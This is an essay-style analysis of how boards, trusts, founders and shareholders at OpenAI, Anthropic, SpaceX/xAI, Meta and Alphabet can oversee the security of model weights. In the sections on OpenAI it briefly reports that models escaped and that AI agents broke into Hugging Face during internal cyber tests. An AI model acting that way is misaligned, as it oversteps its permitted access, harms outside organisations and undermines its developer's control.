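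In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. A cloud company that sells a developer's closed model also normally runs copies of it in its own data centers, so it may have the weights themselves. A pension fund with the same number of shares would receive only the developer's financial accounts.

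Investors can have little formal power over a developer's board. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observers. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for some months but gave up the position in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership. US competition law also limits when one person can serve as a director of two competing companies.

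Investors' informal power can be much greater than their formal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft learned of this only shortly before the public did. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had neither a board seat nor an observer at the time, but it had computers, money and a place for the staff to work.

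Such an investor has good reasons to use its power to demand better security. A theft could reduce the value of its shares and of a product it sells, and it employs far more security staff than any developer. It could also refuse to host a model until the developer fixed a weakness.

But a cloud company that has invested in a developer also has reasons to hold back. Selling a model in many regions puts copies of the weights on more machines, and security experts want them on as few as possible. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also make models that compete with the ones they host. And if the weakness is in the cloud company's own data centers, the shareholder with the most influence is also the supplier that has to explain what went wrong. Habryka's worry that a cloud executive could order a copy of Anthropic's weights is an extreme version of the same conflict.

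Smaller investors should therefore not assume that the cloud company is checking on their behalf. A developer's board should negotiate the security of hosted weights separately from the investment, so that the need for money does not weaken the security terms. At a minimum, the board needs a right to send in auditors, a short deadline for the cloud company to report an intrusion, and a record of which cloud company staff can access the weights. Any director with ties to the cloud company should leave the room when the board discusses these terms.

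### How OpenAI's foundation controls the company

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, through special shares known as Class N. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It does not need a majority of the ordinary shares to do this. At the restructuring it held 26% of them, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

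This control survived because state officials objected to a different plan. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the company should run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, and OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose the change. It dropped that plan in 2025 and made a series of commitments, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for security are:

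- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the foundation's board alone.
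- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a sale of control.

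The first commitment is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors balance the public's interests against shareholders'. An OpenAI director who voted to postpone a security repair to avoid losing revenue would break a rule in the company's charter. But the mission is broad enough that the director could justify the same postponement under the rule by arguing that a quick release keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals and so benefits humanity.

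The arrangement also gives people who own no shares a representative, which is rare. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". A state could go to court if the foundation's directors neglected the mission, and California can ask a San Francisco court to enforce its agreement. California has sued OpenAI over its escaped models, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the agreement. Delaware's only step so far has been the subpoena that Baker reported.

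Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI's page listed eight foundation directors in mid-2026: Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. All but Kolter were also directors of the company. The foundation has since added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board only, which met the deadline for a second separate director. If nobody has left, nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

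OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who attend both sets of meetings will know the business better. But a foundation director who wanted to remove the company's board over a security failure would usually be voting to remove themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That seems too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though the result gave later boards good reason not to try again.

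*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the original plan, notes that two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can also remove company directors, though shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation holds 26% of the shares and each share carries one vote, so removing a director without its support would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors could use this power to punish a director for poor security or for being too cautious, but they are unlikely to succeed in either case.

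The group also worries about a warrant that gives the foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The charity is meant to slow the company down when necessary, but the warrant gives it a large financial interest in the company's growth.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can see and stop

OpenAI set up the committee in 2024 with Altman among its members. That September it became an independent board committee chaired by Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Nakasone used to lead the US National Security Agency, so the committee has had someone who knows how state-backed hackers work. Christiano joined in September 2026. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, but he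 will take no part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

The committee's right to information is good, but it doesn't automatically cover warnings that managers keep from the company's directors. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he gets everything the directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety and security information they are given. He could still miss evidence like the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, which apparently went no further than executives.

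The committee could also ask for its own investigators to look for warnings. Under the California agreement, the company must give the foundation staff, research and access to models, free of charge, to the extent that its mission reasonably requires. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. By the middle of 2026 the foundation still had no executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grants and operations. This looks more like a choice than a lack of power, since the agreement lets the foundation insist on staff.

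The committee oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the release of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it. The company must also give it an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. But neither the contract that creates this right nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs the committee's approval for, say, a new cloud supplier for the weights or the restart of a dangerous test.

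Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is evidence that the committee has real influence, though he did not explain what problems prompted the two formal requests or whether either concerned security.

### The committee before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

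There is no public account of what the committee knew before July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After an incident in early July, the company repaired the system and resumed cyber tests on July 7, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Restarting those tests was clearly a security decision. The committee may not have heard about it, may have heard and not objected, or may have had no right to be consulted. The first seems most likely, because the managers handling the July problem had not themselves understood what colleagues saw in May. If the committee was never told, it needs better reporting. If it accepted the risk, it may need different members, and if it had no say, it needs a wider mandate.

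The committee's best-known power, halting the release of a model, would not have helped because these models did their damage during an internal test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). A committee that waits to review finished models will miss dangers that arise months earlier. Weight theft is one such danger, since a thief can take a model as soon as it exists.

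OpenAI's written rules had similar weaknesses. As Not For Private Gain points out, the company had not updated its main safety framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also lacked the security controls for models with critical capabilities that OpenAI had promised to add before building one. In August 2026, the company decided that its upcoming Astra model might already have critical hacking capabilities. A separate framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with California and EU law, is backed by legal penalties, but it mostly covers models used outside the company and has the least detail on the kind of testing that went wrong.

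The committee became much more visible after the intrusion. OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new controls, which were slowing research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes pauses in training. It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered those pauses, approved the restart of the largest run on August 28, or was only told of these decisions.

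The design has produced oversight of the repairs but no known warning beforehand. That is a poor result for a committee with such wide powers, although few boards would have done better with the information that seems to have reached OpenAI's leaders. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called for management to be replaced and for the board to be held liable if it did nothing. The foundation could replace the company's directors at any time, but there is no sign that it has considered doing so.

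Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October 2026, how it had told the committee about earlier incidents and what the committee did. The request is reasonable, and answering it would not help a hacker. OpenAI could also publish the documents that define the committee's powers, with any sensitive technical details removed.

### Freedom from quarterly pressure

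Private ownership may help security. A listed company that spends heavily on security or delays a product has to explain the effect on its next quarterly results, while a private one can take a longer view. OpenAI hinted at a similar advantage when it filed its draft IPO papers, writing that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether those plans involved security.

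Some research supports the general idea. In a 2015 study of American companies, the economists John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist found that private companies invested substantially more than similar listed ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings. But they measured ordinary business investment rather than security spending, and the typical private company in their study was not preparing for a very large listing.

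In August, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, and Altman said the company would not list in 2026 because it needed to deal with safety. Earlier reports gave a more commercial reason, that he wanted a $1 trillion valuation and advisers doubted the market would pay it. Both reasons may be true. Anthropic delayed training for security reasons in the same year that it prepared to list, so preparing to go public does not rule out this kind of caution.

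Private developers also face pressure to hurry. OpenAI had no quarterly results to publish when its executives told worried employees that tests had to go ahead to keep a release on schedule. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. He attributed this to competition between developers, which affects private and listed companies alike. A private developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from its next funding round must also impress investors.

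The case against private ownership is that outsiders cannot check how a company uses its freedom. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Chris Parker, a business professor at the University of Virginia, compares the problem to product recalls, in which companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot see. Branch (2026) complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what officials and researchers learn.

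Private AI developers face some outside scrutiny. State and European AI laws apply to them, and outside reviewers have examined parts of OpenAI's work. California also learned of many more incidents than OpenAI had made public, but it had to use its legal powers to do so. Ordinary investors don't have such powers, nor do people whose systems an escaped model might attack.

The lack of outside checks seems the more serious problem, because private ownership helps only if managers use it well, and outsiders cannot see whether they do. It is also easier to fix. A developer can stay private and still hire independent testers who report to the board, and publish a dated summary of whether the testers reached the weights. It would keep nearly all of its freedom to spend for the long term.

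If OpenAI lists in 2027, its new shareholders will get regular reports and a share price that reacts to bad news. They may not get much say over the board, because the foundation keeps its sole right to appoint directors for as long as it holds its special shares, and only the foundation's board can give up those shares.

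## Listed developers under founder control

Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed their shares in 2026. Like Alphabet and Meta, they now have a share price that can fall after a security failure. But founders hold most of the votes at all four companies, so other shareholders cannot replace the board without the founders' support, even if it handled a breach badly.

### How share classes separate votes from ownership

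A company can give some shares extra votes, which lets a founder hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. If thieves copy the company's model and the company loses $1 billion in value, the founder loses only $100 million but still decides who sits on the board.

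Such structures have become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, has long objected to such structures. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) said it first endorsed one vote per share in 1985.

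Nasdaq, where Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, treats a company as controlled if one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, lists what a controlled company may do without:

- a board with a majority of independent directors;
- a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors;
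- a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors;
- annual reviews of how those two committees perform.

A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, although a newly listed company has up to a year to fill it entirely with independent directors. This requirement matters because many boards assign oversight of cybersecurity to that committee. But the independence rules mostly concern members' ties to the company, and they do not stop a founder from choosing the members.

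SpaceX planned to use some of the exemptions and did not expect its compensation and nominating committees to be fully independent. Anthropic uses fewer exemptions. Its audit and compensation committees are fully independent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but its nominating committee is not. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she helps choose some of the directors who supervise executives.

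### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of some directors. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the remaining 49.9%. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, have almost no voting rights.

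Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of them can therefore outvote everyone else, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish the results of test attacks on its model weights:

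| Founders | Class A votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least four against | 100% in favor | Fails, with 49.9% in favor and 50.1% against |
| At least four in favor | 100% against | Passes, with 50.1% in favor |
| No majority either way | 70% in favor | Passes, with 70% in favor |

The first row overstates the position of outside investors, because the founders also own Class A shares. Together they hold about 1.7 billion of these shares, including some stock options and similar awards, which is roughly a tenth of the company.

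Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the general votes, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all did so from their present holdings, they would own about 2% of the company and still have a majority of the general votes.

Founder control has no fixed end date. It starts to wind down if the number of eligible founders, out of seven, stays below three for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that another 450 days must pass before the company takes back the share without paying for it, so the process takes about a year and a half.

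Outside investors can still embarrass a director by voting against them. If 30% of all votes were against a director and the founders cast all their votes in favor, about 60% of the Class A votes must have been against (30 ÷ 49.9). A board that cared about its reputation might respond to such a result, but it would not have to.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founder share, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns one Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

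Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None is known mainly for work on computer security.

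Suppose a thief copies Anthropic's weights and the trustees conclude that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, ignored clear warnings. According to NDTV Profit, the trust has no direct power to dismiss him. The trustees would have to persuade their elected directors to dismiss him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with four new directors, who could outvote the other three. This is a real check on the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general votes but cannot use them to decide who fills the trust's seats.

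The trust's majority may be weaker than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, describes only three directors as entirely the trust's choice. The trust nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to the story. This is weak evidence, since the story is a rewrite and rounds the founders' votes to 51%. But Anthropic wrote only that the trust "generally" has authority over these seats, which leaves room for such an exception. If the account is right, the trustees could replace three directors on their own but would need the committee's consent to replace a majority.

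The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Amodei could therefore have won a vote on whether to delay a model for security reasons even if every director chosen by the trust disagreed.

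Others can also override the trust. Anthropic disclosed when it announced the trust in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The charter in force before the listing contained no such override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Overruling the trust may be one of the "limited matters" on which employees' special Class E shares carry votes.

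An override that needs employees' support is better than one the founders could use alone, since employees might side with trustees who had acted in response to a serious security failure. But employees also own stock, depend on the founders for their jobs and may be loyal to them. In 2023, a staff revolt helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI and push out most of the directors who had dismissed him (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure even if nobody formally overrode them.

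The trust has no known power to run or veto security work. According to Libnanews, it appoints and advises, while the directors set strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, states that the trust can stop company decisions. That fits the other descriptions only if it means the trust can do so through the directors it elects.

The trustees have ways to learn about security. The charter gave them advance notice of certain important board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic has also said it consults them on changes to its safety framework and gives them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. They should learn something from these reports about how the company protects its weights, though managers write the reports. Mowshowitz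 thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given who the trustees are and what they can do.

The board's safety and risk committee is a better place for detailed security questions. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it could replace them if they failed to ask the right questions. Neither is a computer security specialist, so the committee probably needs its own technical adviser.

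### SpaceX and Elon Musk's votes

SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Elon Musk held 12.3% of Class A, 93.6% of Class B and 85.1% of all votes when the company filed for its listing in May 2026, according to investingLive (2026). Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine.

Someone could control SpaceX with far fewer shares than Musk has. Just before the offering, Class B shares made up about 45% of the company's shares. A person who owned slightly more than half of the Class B shares, or about 23% of the company, could have chosen most of the board.

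Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Under the charter, only a vote of Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which officials who oversee large investment funds complained that only Musk's own vote could dismiss him. This goes further than ordinary founder control, because directors at most companies can dismiss the chief executive at their next meeting, even if the founder then votes them out. If SpaceX's directors blamed Musk for a theft of xAI's weights, they could not dismiss him.

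Some of the directors might also hesitate to confront Musk. SpaceX warned investors that certain directors and key employees may have conflicts of interest because they also work for, or serve on the boards of, Musk's other companies or other large shareholders. It added in June that many of the steps needed to integrate xAI, including suitable "controls and procedures", were not yet complete. This gives directors a reason to ask how well xAI's weights were protected, though it does not show that they were poorly protected.

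### Suing a Texas corporation

SpaceX is a Texas corporation and has adopted several rules that Texas law has allowed since 2025. The most important one for derivative suits requires a shareholder, or a group of shareholders, to own 3% of the company before suing on its behalf. This rule is in SpaceX's bylaws. The Tech Portal puts SpaceX's value at the offer price at about $1.77 trillion, so 3% was worth about $53 billion. Very few investors own that much of a single company. Several pension funds could combine their shares, but they would all have to agree to sue a company in which they had invested billions.

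SpaceX acknowledged that someone had challenged a similar rule at another Texas company. A federal district court found that rule enforceable, though other courts could disagree.

A group that met the threshold would then face a demanding standard of liability. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in obedience to the law. A plaintiff has to rebut at least one of these presumptions and also prove that the breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

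This standard would matter most for a board that never set up a reporting system. A Delaware judge can infer bad faith from that failure, but in Texas, directors who heard nothing about security could argue that they did not knowingly violate any law. A plaintiff would have a better chance against directors who learned that their company was breaking a specific security rule and let it continue, because that looks like a knowing violation in either state.

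SpaceX's bylaws also limit where and how shareholders can sue, including over securities fraud. The order is complicated:

1. Shareholders must bring nearly all disputes to the Texas Business Court, a special court for commercial cases.
2. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration.
3. If a court decides that it cannot compel arbitration, the case goes to a federal court in Houston.
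4. If that court has no jurisdiction, the case goes to the state courts in the same county.

Arbitration is only the second choice under the rule, although Fortune reported that all shareholder claims would have to go to arbitration. In 2025 the SEC decided that an arbitration clause would not by itself delay a company's listing. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) identifies SpaceX as the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO.

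The ban on class actions, which applies in all of these places, may matter more than arbitration. Suppose an investor bought 100 SpaceX shares at the offer price of $135, and the price fell 10% after news broke that the company had hidden a theft of weights. The investor would have lost $1,350, much less than a lawyer would charge to bring the case. In an ordinary class action, thousands of such investors share one set of lawyers, which is how Alphabet's investors won $350 million over Google+. SpaceX admitted that, for small claims, the extra cost of suing could exceed what a shareholder might recover. It also warned that courts might refuse to enforce parts of these bylaws.

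Its shareholders have little chance of using the ballot instead. To make a proposal, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. If Musk has about 85% of the votes, a sponsor could not reach 67% without soliciting him, and he could then vote the proposal down.

The SEC, state attorneys general and people harmed by a security failure are not bound by these bylaws and can still sue SpaceX. But the company has closed off most of the ways its own investors could hold its directors to account. The corporate governance scholars Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, argue that this should trouble even Musk's greatest admirers. That seems right about security. Investors may have excellent reasons to trust Musk with rockets, but those reasons are little evidence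 of how well xAI protects its weights.

### Meta, Alphabet and the privacy case

Mark Zuckerberg also has special voting shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. According to Meta's 2025 filings, he held about 61% of the votes, though he owned about 13% of the company. He can therefore elect or remove every director.

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half the votes in 2025. Neither had a majority alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote over a security failure, but only if the founders disagreed. This makes Alphabet a little more open to outside pressure than Meta.

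Meta's shareholders have shown that a controlling founder can still be sued. They began a derivative suit in 2018, after the public learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. They accused Zuckerberg and other directors and officers of letting the company violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order requiring it to protect users' privacy. Facebook later paid the agency $5 billion.

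The 2012 order bound Facebook by law, so these shareholders could argue that its leaders had tolerated illegal conduct rather than merely misjudged a risk. In 2019 a Delaware judge ordered the company to give them internal records, which they could use to write a detailed complaint. Another judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2023, and it settled for $190 million soon after the trial opened in 2025.

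Founder control may help a plaintiff show demand futility, because a director whose career or fortune depends on the founder may not count as impartial. But owing a board seat to the founder's votes is not enough by itself to show that a director lacks impartiality.

The Meta case shows that voting control does not bar every claim, but the consequences were modest. The case took more than seven years from filing to settlement approval, and Zuckerberg kept his job and his voting control. The plaintiffs also relied on Delaware's rules for derivative suits. If Meta had been a Texas company with SpaceX's bylaws, they would have needed shares worth tens of billions of dollars to file one.

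### Does founder control help or hurt security?

Founders with secure voting control can protect their company's weights at the expense of this year's profits. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for security reasons and lost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or about $1.7 billion at the third-quarter level. The share price might fall sharply. Investors who wanted a faster release could complain or sell their shares, but they could not elect a board that would release the model sooner.

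Anthropic makes a similar argument for its structure. The company warned investors that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Before it listed, Anthropic delayed training to improve its security, but it had no public shareholders to resist then, so the delay is not evidence that the founder share works.

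Voting control protects founders from shareholders, but not from financial commitments or competition. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, including $69.8 billion within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the IPO, so it could afford a short delay. A long one would be much harder, because the later payments probably depend on rapid growth. Competition also discourages delay. Mowshowitz understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow the pace of AI development on its own, which is in tension with Amodei's promise.

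The case against founder control is that the same votes protect founders who neglect security. Meta's record on child safety illustrates a similar risk. For years, shareholders tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes let him disregard them. The company faced a serious cost only when others made legal claims, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children. People harmed by an attacker using a stolen model might have no such claim against the developer, or might never learn where the attacker got the model.

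Founders who own little of the company lose little when its value falls. If a theft cost Anthropic's shareholders $100 billion, the seven founders would lose about $10 billion today, but only about $2 billion if they had donated 80% of their shares. A smaller stake also gives them less to gain from a rushed launch, so it could either help or harm security. It does make security depend more on the founders' sense of responsibility and less on their wealth.

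Research on dual-class companies has mostly measured financial results. Ritter found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over the next three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept extra votes only for unusually promising founders, so these results do not prove that the votes cause success.

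Other research is less favorable. In a 2009 study of American dual-class companies, the economists Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that chief executives received higher pay, and made acquisitions that were worse for shareholders, when the gap between insiders' share of votes and their share of ownership was wider. Unchecked managers seem to favor themselves when a decision affects their pay or the size of their company, but these findings don't show whether they also neglect security.

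These results are only indirect evidence, because none of them measures breaches, security budgets or what happens to directors after a failure. No study could yet test whether founder control prevents thefts of leading closed models, since no such theft is publicly known. The choice must therefore depend mainly on how each arrangement would work if the founders turned out to be careless.

On that test, the argument against unchecked control seems stronger. Founders who care about security need protection from impatient investors, but not from everyone. Anthropic's design is broadly right because it shields the founders from public shareholders while giving a separate trust power over most board seats. Its value depends on whether the trust can replace four directors without the founders' consent and exactly what majority can overrule the trust. Investors should want both points stated plainly.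 The Standard also reports that, once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make them harder for shareholders to replace.

SpaceX has no comparable body. Neither its board nor its other shareholders could remove Musk if he neglected security, though he may well take it seriously. Meta's board can at least dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors.

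A company could give outside investors some influence without ending founder control. Italian law reserves at least one board seat at listed companies for a candidate nominated by minority shareholders. A developer could adopt a similar rule for one seat on its audit committee. That director could not outvote the directors chosen by the founders, but could ask to see the results of test attacks on the model weights and make sure the minutes recorded it if the request was refused.

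### Who can act at each developer

The table covers the main rights of shareholders and controlling bodies. In the column on derivative suits, "any shareholder" means anyone who owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong. The entries for Meta and Alphabet are as of 2025.

| Developer | Who can remove directors | Who can bring a derivative suit | Who can inspect records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its foundation; two-thirds of shareholders' votes can also remove some directors | Any shareholder; at least 2% of shares to challenge how directors balance profit and public benefit | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |
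| Anthropic | The trust, for its four seats, though one reportedly needs the nominating committee's consent; the founders, for the other three | Any shareholder; $2 million of shares, about 24,100 at the offer price, to challenge the balance | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Holders of at least 3%, about $53 billion at the offer price | Shareholders with a proper purpose who have held shares for six months or own 5%; Texas law excludes most emails and texts |
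| Meta | Zuckerberg | Any shareholder | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Any shareholder | Any shareholder with a proper purpose |
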